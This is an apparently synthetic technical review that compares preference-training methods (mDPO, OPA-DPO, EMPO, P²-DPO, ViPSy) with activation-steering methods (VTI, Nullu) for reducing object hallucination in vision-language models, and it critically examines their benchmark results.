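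In this run, the training images added nothing measurable. The result is weaker evidence about preference training in general, because ordinary DPO hardly worked on these pairs, so training without images had little improvement to match. DPO raised Bunny's MMHal-Bench score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, and the share of Object HalBench answers with a hallucination rose slightly, from 43.0% to 44.3%. The same test on a recipe that cuts hallucinations sharply, such as RLAIF-V, would be more informative.

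### Pairing one answer with two images

Wang and colleagues' remedy is a second kind of preference pair, in which the answer stays the same and only the image differs:

L_image = −log σ(β × [R(y₊, true image) − R(y₊, altered image)])

R is the log-ratio from ordinary DPO, computed here with either the original or the altered image. The altered image is a random crop of less than 20% of the original, so it lacks much of the information needed for the answer.

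A general change of style no longer lowers the loss. If training makes plainly worded answers seven times as probable for any image, both log-ratios rise by about 2, so their difference stays at zero and the loss doesn't change. Only a change that depends on the image can lower it, but that change need not involve checking individual objects. The model could also make every detailed description less probable when the picture looks like a fragment.

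A third term, called the anchor, discourages the model from making the chosen answer less probable, which plain DPO allows:

L_anchor = −log σ(β × R(y₊, true image))

The full mDPO loss adds these two terms to the ordinary DPO loss. Wang and colleagues compared mDPO with ordinary DPO using the same pairs and training settings.

| Model and training | Object HalBench, answers | AMBER, answers | AMBER coverage | MMHal-Bench score |
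|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B, unmodified | 43.0% | 64.9% | 75.6% | 2.11 |
| Bunny-3B, DPO | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% | 2.28 |
| Bunny-3B, mDPO | 27.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% | 2.96 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, unmodified | 54.7% | 34.7% | 51.8% | 2.19 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 2.14 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% | 2.39 |

The image pairs reduced hallucination more than the anchor did. On Object HalBench, Bunny's hallucination rate was 34.3% with image pairs alone and 40.3% with the anchor alone. When Wang and colleagues used an unrelated picture instead of a crop as the altered image, the rate was 40.7%, about the same as with no image pairs. They think an unrelated picture is too easy to identify, so the model learns little from rejecting it.

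Part of Bunny's improvement comes from naming fewer objects, since its coverage fell by 8 points. LLaVA-1.5 provides stronger evidence for mDPO, because its hallucination rate on AMBER fell by 10 points compared with the unmodified model while its coverage rose slightly.

About half of mDPO's advantage over DPO on MMHal-Bench comes from questions that contain a false claim about the image. Bunny's average score on these questions was 0.83 before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model now checks the question against the image. But a model that had only become more likely to reject any claim in a question would also score higher, so a fair test would need matching questions whose claims are true.

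### Why answers from elsewhere teach little

Another weakness of the Silkie pairs is that their answers are off-policy, meaning that other models wrote them. Image pairs don't address this. RLAIF-V had already worked better with pairs of the model's own answers than with more accurate human texts. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, based on the KL penalty that DPO inherits from reinforcement learning.

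The penalty becomes infinite if the trained model gives any probability to an answer that the reference model would never write. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO can never teach such an answer. This holds only for answers with a probability of exactly zero, and a language model gives every sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability. The penalty for unlikely answers is moderate. If the reference model gives an answer a probability of one in a million and the trained model gives it 10%, that answer adds only about 1.15 (0.1 × log(100,000)) to the KL divergence.

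A second part of their argument is more convincing. DPO measures relative change, so an answer that becomes 100 times as probable has a log-ratio of 4.6 whatever its starting probability. An answer that rises from 0.5% to 50% now appears half the time. A rise from one in a billion to one in ten million lowers the loss by the same amount, but the model still almost never writes the answer. Each training step also has less effect as the log-ratio grows, so training slows long before an answer that rare becomes likely.

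Yang and colleagues examined 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily corrected. Plain DPO hardly raised the probability that LLaVA-1.5 assigned to the corrected versions. Their remedy, OPA-DPO, first trains the model on the corrected answers and a set of reference answers with ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model then serves as both the starting point and the reference model for DPO. The DPO stage also includes image pairs and an anchor, as in mDPO.

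For the 7B model, the average KL divergence per token between the trained and original models was 0.039 after DPO alone, 0.276 after fine-tuning alone and 0.371 after the full recipe of fine-tuning followed by DPO. In the full recipe, the DPO stage moved the model only 0.025 from the fine-tuned model, so most of the shift in what the model tends to write came from ordinary fine-tuning. The short DPO stage still halved the share of AMBER answers containing a hallucination, from 23.2% after fine-tuning alone to 11.6% after both stages. That share was 34.7% for the unmodified model and 22.6% after DPO alone.

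This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy data, because the full recipe also trains for longer on the same answers. Yu, Xu and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025). After a first round of off-policy training, LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote five answers to each prompt. The researchers had built a classifier from another vision-language model and 8,400 labelled answers, and they used it to estimate how likely each answer was to contain a hallucination. The answer with the lowest estimate became the chosen one, and the answer with the highest became the rejected one. They dropped prompts for which all five answers passed or all five failed, so the classifier had flagged none of the chosen answers.

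They then replaced the chosen answers with the reference answers from the original datasets, keeping the rejected answers and the plain DPO loss. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose from 13.7% with the model's own answers to 24.3% with the reference answers, and on MMHal-Bench it rose from 34% to 48%. RLAIF-V's similar test had shown an even larger gap on Object HalBench, so two groups with different judges have found that who writes the chosen answer matters a great deal.

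Yu, Xu and colleagues also give a proof, but it explains less than the experiment. Suppose the picture shows two cats, the model's most probable next word is "three", and the reference answer says "a pair of cats". The proof shows that a training step on the reference answer makes "a" more probable but cannot bring "two" any closer to overtaking "three". It assumes that only the last layer changes and that the model trains on the reference text alone. The second assumption does not hold for DPO, which also lowers the probability of the rejected answer, where "three" appears. In both arms of the experiment, the rejected answers were the model's own.

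On-policy pairs reduce differences in style, but they still don't force the model to look at the image.

### Editing the objects in the image

A crop damages the whole picture. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, made a more precise change. Their method, EMPO, works as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, picks out the objects named in the question and the answer.
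2. An object detector finds them in the image.
3. An image generator removes 30% of them or replaces them with something plausible, such as an object that often appears in that kind of scene.
4. A check with CLIP confirms that the edit worked.

The edited picture becomes the rejected image for the same question and answer. Because only the mouse is removed and the laptop stays on the desk, the model cannot distinguish the two images by noticing that one is a fragment or by relying on which objects usually appear together. It might still detect traces left by the image generator.

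Wu and colleagues add pairs with edited questions and pairs with different answers, and give extra weight in the loss to tokens that name the edited objects. They report a relative reduction of 85.9% in LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench. If the baseline is the unmodified model's 52.3%, the new rate is about 7.4%. RLAIF-V, which supplied one of their two training sets, has a rate of 8.5% in the same table. The edited images and questions would then have lowered the rate by only about one percentage point more than the answers alone can, although the training procedures also differ in other ways.

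### Changing what the model sees when it writes the pairs

A method can also use the image earlier, when the model writes the two answers. In *P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model writes both answers itself and no judge compares them. For the first type of pair, the method finds the region of the image that the model attends to most while answering. The chosen answer comes from the original image together with an enlarged view of that region, and the rejected answer comes from an image with the region partly erased. For the second type, the chosen answer comes from the clean image, using a decoding method that favours words whose probability drops when noise is added to the image. The rejected answer comes from the noisy image. The model is then trained on both answers with the noisy image, so that it learns to answer as if the image were clean.

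Zhang and colleagues also add a calibration loss, which raises the probability of the chosen answer given the enlarged view relative to its probability given the image with the region erased. This loss serves much the same purpose as the image pairs in mDPO.

P²-DPO is compared mainly with DPO on RLHF-V's human corrections, and it takes its prompts from the same dataset. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of AMBER answers with a hallucination was 36.4% before training, 34.5% after DPO on the corrections and 26.7% after P²-DPO. The paper's ablations give 29.3% for what appears to be the same P²-DPO model, so the advantage over DPO is between 5 and 8 points. P²-DPO lowered the rate less on newer models, from 29.0% to 24.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 39.1% to 38.2% for the 3B version.

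P²-DPO's pairs are both visual and on-policy, so this comparison changes two things at once. The ablations help a little to separate these effects. With the same on-policy pairs, removing the calibration loss raised LLaVA-1.5's rate from 29.3% to 33.1%. Both types of pair also seem necessary, because removing either one raised the rate to about 34%, close to that of DPO on human corrections.

*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) introduces ViPSy, a method that uses the image to guide how both the preferred and rejected answers are written. The model captions an image several times, and an image generator draws a new picture from each caption. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, lists what each new picture shares with the original, then merges the lists into a description of the recurring objects. The model in training receives this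 description as a hint and writes several answers, and the larger model selects the best and worst grounded. Training uses plain DPO with only the original image and prompt, so the model has to learn to write well-grounded answers without the hint.

ViPSy lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate from 51.3% to 4.0% on Object HalBench and from 36.8% to 9.6% on AMBER. In the same table, RLAIF-V's rates are 8.6% and 15.8%. The two methods differ in their judges as well as in the hint, and a 72-billion-parameter judge may account for some of the gap in results.

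### Context blindness

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, measure how much a model's preference depends on its input. They take training pairs that come with a helpful caption as well as an image, and compute the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers twice:

contextual preference gain = β × [gap with the caption − gap without it]

After DPO and two of its variants, the gain was close to zero for most pairs. Models with a higher gain tended to hallucinate less. Ko and colleagues conclude that models still ignore context after DPO, and their method, C²-DPO, adds a loss term that rewards a larger gain. Another term keeps the preference correct without the caption, to prevent the model from increasing the gain just by doing worse when the caption is missing. They report that C²-DPO lowered Qwen2-VL-2B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench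 by a relative 36%.

This measurement removes only the caption and keeps the image. A gain near zero could mean that the model does not use its input, or that it already gets from the image what the caption would add. C²-DPO also improved factual accuracy in text-only experiments, so at least part of its benefit does not depend on vision.

### Better seeing or more caution

In the controlled comparisons that report coverage, models trained on image pairs named fewer of the objects actually present in the image. If this training improved visual perception, one might expect them to name at least as many.

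| What the researchers added | Model | AMBER, answers with a hallucination | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image pairs and anchor (Wang and colleagues) | Bunny-3B | 58.9% → 37.7% | 74.1% → 67.4% |
| Image pairs and anchor (Wang and colleagues) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.5% → 24.5% | 55.1% → 52.4% |
| Image pairs (Yang and colleagues) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 15.4% → 11.6% | 50.7% → 47.9% |
| Image pairs (Yang and colleagues) | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 16.9% → 12.8% | 53.1% → 48.3% |
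| Fine-tuning before DPO (Yang and colleagues) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 22.6% → 11.6% | 48.0% → 47.9% |
| Fine-tuning before DPO (Yang and colleagues) | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 27.5% → 12.8% | 50.4% → 48.3% |

Without Yang and colleagues' image pairs, which hide 30% of the pixels, about one answer in six got stuck repeating a phrase or sentence. The pairs may therefore have improved the training in ways unrelated to vision, which complicates the comparison. The fine-tuning stage reduced hallucinations more than the image pairs did, with a smaller loss of coverage.

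Yes/no questions show the caution more clearly. On adversarial POPE, OPA-DPO raised the precision of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 89.1% to 95.6% but lowered its accuracy from 84.9% to 82.6%. Half of the questions concern objects that are present, so these figures imply that the trained model wrongly says yes to about 3% of absent objects, down from 10%, and recognises about 68% of present objects, down from 80%. Yang and colleagues describe the trained models as slightly conservative.

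Tests that a model cannot pass just by being more cautious give better evidence that it uses the image. Zhang and colleagues asked questions about text in photographs and counted only cases where the model's attention was already on the right region. Accuracy was 66.3% for unmodified LLaVA-1.5, 65.7% after DPO on human corrections and 70.1% after P²-DPO. The three models may not have been scored on exactly the same questions, because each model's attention determined which ones were counted. With moderate noise added to POPE's images, P²-DPO's F1 was more than 4 points above the unmodified model's, though P²-DPO had been trained with the same kind of noise.

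ViPSy raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on three general tests of visual understanding: from 33.4% to 35.4% on MMStar, from 23.3% to 30.6% on MMVP and from 61.9% to 64.4% on CV-Bench. A more careful style of description seems unlikely to explain these gains. A model can have a low hallucination rate and still do poorly on such tests. In the same table, RLAIF-V had one of the lowest hallucination rates but scored 42.4% on CV-Bench, almost 20 points below the model it started from.

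## Inference-time experiments that stabilise visual features

Steering can change the visual features directly, whereas preference training affects them only indirectly, if at all, through a loss computed on text. Liu, Ye and colleagues designed Visual and Textual Intervention (VTI) to make use of this. Its encoder vectors are intended to make the visual features more stable, and its decoder vectors to move the model away from false captions. They first described VTI in a 2024 preprint. The conference version, Liu, Ye and Zou's *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (2025), has almost the same results but gives different settings for some of them.

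### The general form of steering

Researchers first used steering on text-only language models, to change qualities such as sentiment or honesty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Where It Matters*, write out the usual recipe for vision-language models. The model processes the same text with and without the image, and the researchers record its hidden states h at each layer l and token position t. They average the differences into one direction per layer and add it to the hidden states when the model runs on new inputs:

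d(l) = average over examples and tokens of [h(l, t) with the image − h(l, t) without it]

h′(l, t) = h(l, t) + α × d(l)

Steering moves every hidden state by the same amount in the same direction. If a hidden state consisted of only two numbers, d were (0, 1) and the strength α were 0.5, then (3, 1) would become (3, 1.5) and (−2, 4) would become (−2, 4.5).

What the direction represents depends on how the two sets of examples differ. One option is to compare inputs with and without the image, which is meant to make the model rely more on the image. VTI makes two other comparisons, one between averaged and clean features and one between true and false captions.

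The researchers also choose where to add the vector and whether it depends on the current hidden state. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang (2026) explains that the place matters because the decoder stores part of what it computed for earlier tokens and reuses it for each new one, so a change to an image token can influence the whole answer. VTI changes the encoder's hidden states once per image, before the decoder starts, which affects all the information the decoder receives about the image. It changes the decoder's hidden states repeatedly as the model writes. Both changes are fixed, so neither depends on what the image shows.

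Almost any large change to the hidden states will alter the model's answer, and it might reduce hallucination just by making captions shorter or vaguer. A drop in hallucination after steering therefore doesn't prove that the direction represents what its designers intended, so Huang recommends comparing a steering vector with random vectors of the same size.

### Noise, averaging and unstable features

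VTI began with the observation that about 15% of visual features are unstable under noise, and that averaging features over disturbed copies of an image reduces hallucination. Liu, Ye and colleagues disturbed 50 copies of each image with either random noise or masks that hid 10% or 30% of the picture. The more copies they averaged, the fewer captions contained a false object, with every disturbance.

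A simple model shows what averaging can and cannot do. Suppose a disturbance changes a feature in two ways:

feature of a disturbed copy = clean feature + b + random error

Here b is a systematic shift, the same for every copy of the image. Averaging over 50 copies divides the variance of the random error by 50, so the error's typical size falls to about a seventh, but it leaves b unchanged. For example, if masking part of a picture makes every feature look a little more like a feature of an empty picture, the average will have that bias too.

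The researchers averaged all the features, so the experiment doesn't show that the unstable 15% cause the false objects. One could test that by averaging only the unstable features.

Averaging over 50 copies of each new image at run time also requires 50 passes through the encoder, and an encoder trained on clean pictures loses detail when parts of the image are missing. VTI instead measures the effect of averaging just once, on a small set of example images, and adds it to the features of every later image.

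### Computing the visual direction

The visual direction comes from 50 example images from COCO. (The conference version gives 80 in one place and 50 elsewhere.)

1. Make 50 copies of each image and cover each copy with a different random mask.
2. Run the copies through the encoder and average their hidden states, separately for each layer and patch position.
3. Subtract the hidden state that the clean image produces at the same layer and position.
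4. Collect these differences from all the example images and find their first principal direction, which summarises the main pattern in them.

In symbols, for one layer and one position:

Δ(v) = (1/m) × [h(C₁(v)) + h(C₂(v)) + … + h(Cₘ(v))] − h(v)

d_vision = first principal direction of Δ(v₁), Δ(v₂), …, Δ(v_N)

h′ = h + α × d_vision

C₁(v) to Cₘ(v) are the masked copies of image v, m is the number of copies, and N is the number of example images. The last step is meant to discard details specific to each image and keep the effect that averaging has on images in general.

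This produces a separate direction for each of the 576 patches in each of LLaVA-1.5's 24 encoder layers, nearly 14,000 in all. Preparing them takes 2,500 passes through the encoder for the masked copies and 50 for the clean images. After that, the only extra computation is some additions.

### Computing the text direction

Liu, Ye and colleagues needed pairs of true and hallucinated captions for the decoder. GPT-3.5 took the true caption for each example image and listed objects that often appear alongside the ones it mentioned. LLaVA-1.5 then wrote a description that included one object from this list and another from a list of uncertain objects. In the paper's example, a young man sits on a pile of luggage on a train or bus, and the hallucinated version gives another passenger a water bottle.

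The decoder then reads each caption together with its image, and the direction comes from the hidden states at the last token:

Δ_text = h(v, true caption) − h(v, hallucinated caption)

d_text = first principal direction of Δ_text over all the example pairs

h′ = h + β × d_text

Each decoder layer has one such vector. By that last token, the decoder has processed the whole caption, so its hidden state can reflect anything in the text. During inference, VTI adds each layer's vector to that layer's hidden states for the tokens the decoder is processing.

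These pairs look a lot like preference pairs, and they too can differ in more than the hallucination. In the luggage example, the captions differ in more than the water bottle. The true one is about 130 words long and the false one about 80, and the false one ends by saying it is uncertain what a man is doing. Using 50 pairs cancels accidental differences, but if the hallucinated captions are usually shorter or more hesitant, the direction will contain that too. In Lu and colleagues' self-injected pairs, most sentences are identical in both texts, which would be a cleaner contrast for steering as well.

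### Results on captions

On 500 COCO images, VTI reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an object not in the image from 51.0% to 35.8%. Liu, Ye and colleagues also tested each direction separately and repeated the experiment on InstructBLIP, another open model.

| Model and steering | Captions with a false object | Object mentions that are false | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
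| LLaVA-1.5, unmodified | 51.0% | 15.2% | 75.2% | 102.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, visual direction | 43.2% | 12.7% | 78.6% | 93.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, text direction | 41.0% | 12.9% | 78.3% | 92.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, both | 35.8% | 11.1% | 76.8% | 93.8 |
| InstructBLIP, unmodified | 54.0% | 18.1% | 71.1% | 115.3 |
| InstructBLIP, visual direction | 49.1% | 12.1% | 72.5% | 104.2 |
| InstructBLIP, text direction | 48.7% | 14.2% | 72.1% | 98.7 |
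| InstructBLIP, both | 43.4% | 11.8% | 70.1% | 105.8 |

LLaVA-1.5's captions became about 8% shorter, which explains only a small part of the improvement. If false objects were spread evenly through a caption, shortening it by 8% would lower the share of faulty captions from 51% to about 48%. False objects are more common near the end, so the effect of length may be somewhat larger, but it is unlikely to account for the 15-point improvement.

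Coverage rose slightly for LLaVA-1.5, whereas most of the training methods that use image pairs reduced it. The steered model named more of the objects that were in the image and fewer that weren't, so it had not simply become more reluctant to name objects. For InstructBLIP, coverage fell by one point.

The two directions seem to correct largely different captions. For LLaVA-1.5, the visual direction left 85% of the faulty captions uncorrected and the text direction left 80%. If the two worked independently, using both would leave 68%, or 34.7% of all captions, close to the 35.8% in the table. The same calculation for InstructBLIP predicts 44.3%, against a measured 43.4%. These results are consistent with some hallucinations starting in the encoder and others in the decoder, but also with two general-purpose interventions that each remove a random share of the errors.

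Liu, Ye and colleagues also conclude that the visual direction is better at reducing false mentions and the text direction at reducing faulty captions. The evidence is weak. With 500 captions, each percentage in the first column has a sampling error of about 2 points, which is as large as the difference between the two directions for LLaVA-1.5. Only the false mentions for InstructBLIP, 12.1% against 14.2%, give the claim some support.

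VTI also did better than VCD and OPERA, two methods that change how the decoder picks words. *Revis* (2026) describes VCD as comparing predictions from the original image and a masked one to penalise words that come from the language prior. OPERA penalises attention patterns that often come before a hallucination. On LLaVA-1.5, VCD left the share of faulty captions at 51.0%, and OPERA reduced it to 47.0%.

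### Results on questions

Averaged over the three kinds of question in POPE, accuracy rose from 79.8% to 86.5% for LLaVA-1.5, from 76.3% to 81.8% for InstructBLIP, and from 83.5% to 85.2% for Qwen-VL, a third open model.

The precision and recall figures show that VTI reduced both missed objects and false yes answers on adversarial questions. Unmodified LLaVA-1.5 recognised about 77% of the objects that were present and wrongly answered yes for about 24% of those that were absent. With VTI, it recognised 80% and wrongly answered yes for about 15%. OPA-DPO, one of the training methods, had also reduced false yes answers on this kind of question, but made the model miss more real objects.

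Steering affected Qwen-VL differently. On POPE's adversarial questions, its recall rose from 70.6% to 77.7%, but its precision fell from 91.3% to 88.2%. These figures imply that it wrongly said yes to about 7% of absent objects before steering and to at least 10% afterwards, so it hallucinated slightly more. Its accuracy still improved because it missed fewer real objects. The same pattern appears on the random and popular questions.

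On MMHal-Bench, the share of LLaVA-1.5's answers with a hallucination fell from 62% to 51%, a drop of about 10 answers out of 96, and the average grade rose from 1.99 to 2.90 out of 6. Grades improved in all eight categories, including attributes (2.58 to 3.75), comparisons (2.58 to 3.50) and spatial relations (2.00 to 2.83), so the benefit may extend beyond invented objects, though each category has only 12 questions. Liu, Ye and colleagues found that the visual direction helped more with attributes and comparisons, and the text direction more with counting and with questions about things that aren't in the image. This is roughly what we would expect if the visual direction improves the features and the text direction weakens the language prior.

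### Fixed directions, different strengths

Liu, Ye and colleagues call VTI task-agnostic because they compute the directions once and use them on every benchmark, but the steering strengths vary by task. For captions, the preprint gives α = 0.2 and β = 0.4 when both directions are used, and 0.4 for either direction alone. For all other tests, it gives 0.9 for both. The conference version gives 0.4 for both on captions, yet reports identical caption results. It is therefore unclear which setting produced the combined result, and whether the ablations used the visual direction at the same strength as the full method.

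The strength makes a large difference. In a separate test with captions, the share with a false object fell steadily as both strengths increased together:

| α and β | Captions with a false object |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% |
| 0.3 | 41.8% |
| 0.5 | 35.2% |
| 0.8 | 21.8% |

The last value, 21.8%, is far better than the 35.8% in the main results. For the main results, the researchers used weaker steering to keep the captions at a similar length, which suggests that strong steering shortens them. The test that produced the 21.8% doesn't include coverage or length, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from captions that say less. The unmodified model also scores 57.4% in this test, compared with 51.0% in the main results, which shows how much scores can vary even within one paper.

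The researchers tried ten values for each strength, or up to 100 combinations. They do not describe a separate set of images for choosing between these combinations. If they chose the values by their benchmark scores, the reported improvements will be somewhat too high. Using different strengths for different tasks is also awkward in practice, since a deployed model receives requests for captions and short questions in any order. A strength of 0.9 may suit a yes/no question but cut a description short.

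### What the visual direction encodes

VTI's visual direction is supposed to represent stability, but the way it is computed gives reason to doubt this. The masks hid 10% or 30% of each image in the motivating experiment, but 99% when Liu, Ye and colleagues computed the direction. The paper describes the method as averaging over mildly corrupted images, even though a 99% mask leaves almost nothing of the image.

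If the masks cover whole patches of the size the encoder uses, each copy of a LLaVA-1.5 image shows only about 6 of its 576 patches. The chance that a given patch is hidden in all 50 copies is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. For most positions, then, the averaged feature comes from copies that all hide that part of the picture, so it mostly reflects how the encoder responds to a nearly empty image.

In the simple model from earlier, this makes the systematic shift b very large. The difference Δ is the averaged feature minus the clean one, so it doesn't include the clean image's random error, and averaging has removed most of the error from the masked copies. Δ is therefore mainly b, the difference between a nearly empty picture and a full one, and the direction may represent the absence of visual content more than the stability of visual features.

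Adding a fixed vector also cannot stabilise a feature at the layer where it is added. If two noisy copies of an image give a feature the values 2 and 4, adding 5 gives 7 and 9, which are still 2 apart. Later layers can reduce the gap because each layer rescales the hidden states before using them, so a large constant makes the varying part a smaller share of the whole. But it also shrinks the part that distinguishes one image from another. The features do vary less under VTI, according to the paper's own measurements, but lower variance alone doesn't mean better features, since an encoder that returned the same vector for every image would have no variance and couldn't tell images apart.

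With the visual direction alone, coverage of objects in the captions rose from 75.2% to 78.6%. This counts against the most pessimistic reading, that the direction merely erases information, because the model should then have recognised fewer objects. At moderate strength, the vector therefore helps LLaVA-1.5, even if stability is the wrong name for its effect. One guess is that it weakens fine details that the decoder tends to misread while leaving large objects easy to recognise. Measuring coverage separately for small and large objects would be one way to check this.

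An ablation on MMHal-Bench is also hard to fit with the paper's explanation. With one principal direction, the hallucination rate was 51.04%, and with three it was exactly the same. When the researchers used a simple average instead, the rate was 57.96%, not far below the unmodified model's 61.46%. If averaging features shifted every image in much the same way, a simple average of the shifts ought to capture that well. The gap between the two versions is only six or seven answers, and the vectors may have had different lengths, so this is a minor puzzle. (The figure of 57.96% also doesn't correspond to a whole number of answers out of 96.)

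A few experiments that need little compute could settle whether the direction works by stabilising visual features. One is to recompute the direction with masks that hide 10% or 30% of the image, as in the motivating experiment. The paper's ablations vary the strengths and the number of principal directions, but not the mask ratio. If the 10% direction worked as well as the 99% one, the case for stability would be much stronger. Another is to replace the direction with the plain difference between an empty image and a real one, or with a random direction of the same length. If a random direction worked nearly as well, the elaborate construction would be unnecessary.

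None of this applies to the text direction, which involves no masking and, used alone, reduced faulty captions at least as much. A good part of VTI's effect therefore doesn't depend on stabilising anything in the encoder.

### Replications and newer models

Other researchers have since used VTI as a baseline. *Steer Where It Matters* compares VTI and preference training on LLaVA-1.5-7B in the same table. It also includes HallusionBench, a set of questions designed to expose visual illusions and reliance on the language prior.

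| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE accuracy | AMBER, answers with a hallucination | AMBER coverage | HallusionBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 85.1% | 36.4% | 50.3% | 45.7% |
| VTI | 84.8% | 27.0% | 47.2% | 44.1% |
| DPO on RLHF-V's human corrections | 86.4% | 27.3% | 49.7% | 51.3% |

The improvement on AMBER is good evidence for VTI, because AMBER's images don't come from COCO, the source of VTI's example images. But the 7-point gain on POPE disappeared. The unmodified model scored 85.1% here and 79.8% in VTI's own paper, so a low baseline may explain much of the original gain. On adversarial questions, VTI scored slightly lower than no steering (80.4% against 81.8%). The result could also understate VTI's performance, because VTI is sensitive to its steering strengths and the developers of a competing method had little reason to tune them.

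Zhang, Li and colleagues probably copied the table's caption results for VTI from VTI's own paper, so these results are not an independent check. The values match exactly, at 35.8% and 11.1% with 76.8% coverage, although the two papers report different values for the unmodified model. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' table, the unmodified model has a false object in 46.0% of captions and 78.9% coverage. Compared with that baseline, VTI's improvement shrinks from 15 points to 10, and its small gain in coverage becomes a small loss.

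VTI steering and DPO on the RLHF-V corrections reduce hallucinations on AMBER by almost the same amount, though VTI loses slightly more coverage. On AMBER's yes/no questions, VTI has the higher F1 on relations (68.3 against 64.6), while DPO has the higher F1 on existence (90.7 against 85.8) and attributes (72.6 against 67.5). However, this DPO recipe is one of the weaker forms of preference training. HSA-DPO reduced LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on AMBER to 13.4% and ViPSy reduced it to 9.6%, both from nearly the same starting rate. VTI reduced it only to 27.0%, but it needs just 50 example images and no training.

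VISTA, a related steering method, has a similar gap between its original and later results. Li and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *The Hidden Life of Tokens*. It strengthens visual information in the hidden states and uses early layers to choose words. They report that it reduces hallucination in open-ended answers by about 40% on average across four model architectures. In the comparison by Zhang, Li and colleagues, VISTA lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a false object only from 46.0% to 44.6%. It reduced the AMBER rate to 27.1%, but coverage fell from 50.3% to 39.9%.

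VTI's own experiments used LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, all from 2023. *Steer Where It Matters* also tests the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but not with VTI. Without any intervention, 24.0% of this model's captions mention an object that isn't in the image, a lower rate than LLaVA-1.5 has with VTI. VTI's smallest gain on POPE was on Qwen-VL, which had the highest accuracy before steering and gave more false yes answers after it. A fixed vector may help less when a model already makes fewer mistakes.

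## How a weight update and an added vector compare mathematically

A steering vector can also be stored in the weights with exactly the same effect, so VTI's added vectors differ less from DPO's weight changes than they seem to. It matters more whether the change to a hidden state depends on the input.

### Steering as a change of bias

Much of the computation in a layer has the form y = W·x + b. The layer multiplies an input vector x by a matrix of weights W and adds a fixed vector b, called the bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write steering and LoRA as two changes to this formula:

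steering: y = W·x + (b + αd)

LoRA: y = (W + BA)·x + b = W·x + b + BA·x

Steering replaces the bias b with b + αd. Saving the new bias with the model removes the extra step when the model runs, but the same vector αd is still added to every hidden state. LoRA adds BA·x, where A and B are the two thin matrices it learns, so the change depends on the input x. Full fine-tuning can change both the weight matrix W and the bias b.

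In a rank-one LoRA update, B is a single column and A is a single row, so the change to the layer's output is B multiplied by the number A·x. The change always lies along B, but the input x determines its size and sign. A rank-64 update adds 64 such changes together. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, this update requires 524,288 numbers, while a steering vector requires 4,096.

VTI's decoder vectors fit this description, but its encoder vectors would need a separate bias for each patch position. In both cases, the change is fixed only at the layer where VTI adds it. Later layers are non-linear, so the same vector can change the answer about one image but not about another.

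### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the first measures how strongly the model tends towards hallucination. The hallucination direction is then v = (1, 0). The state (3, 1) comes from an answer that is about to include a hallucination, and (0, 2) comes from one that is not.

| Operation | Hallucinating state (3, 1) | Clean state (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 1.5 along v | (1.5, 1) | (−1.5, 2) |
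| Halve the component along v | (1.5, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Project out the component along v | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |

Subtracting and halving have the same effect on the hallucinating state. But subtraction also moves the clean state's component along v from zero to −1.5, a value that may have been rare in the inputs to later layers during training. Halving and projection don't change the clean state because its component along v is already zero.

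Both of these operations follow one formula, with c = 0.5 for halving and c = 1 for projection:

h′ = h − c × (v·h) × v

This is the same as multiplying h by the matrix I − c·vvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Building it into the weights is a rank-one change, which LoRA could learn. A single steering vector could not do the same, because it would have to add (−1.5, 0) to one state and nothing to the other.

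A change that depends on the input can still do damage. Suppose the state (2, 2) comes from a picture that really contains a computer mouse, and its first number is partly evidence for that mouse. Projection turns the state into (0, 2) and discards the evidence. A direction like this is called entangled, because changing it affects other behaviour along with hallucination. Both weight edits and steering can have this problem.

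### Nullu: directions from captions, built into the weights

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Nullu*, compute directions from pairs of captions, much as VTI does, but then project them out of the model's weights. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take images with an accurate description and a hallucinated version of it, in which GPT-3.5 has replaced objects with likely false ones.
2. Run the model on each image with each description, and average the features over all tokens, separately for each layer.
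3. Subtract the truthful features from the hallucinated ones. Each pair gives one row of a difference matrix E.
4. Use singular value decomposition to find the main directions in E. This method produces perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the difference each accounts for.
5. Keep the first k directions and project them out of the weights of the layer's feed-forward network.

In symbols:

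E = X_hallucinated − X_truthful = UΣVᵀ

W_edited = (I − V_k V_kᵀ)·W

The columns of V_k are the k directions, and Σ holds their singular values, which measure their importance. For LLaVA-1.5, Yang, Zheng and colleagues use four directions per layer and edit the upper half of the decoder's 32 layers.

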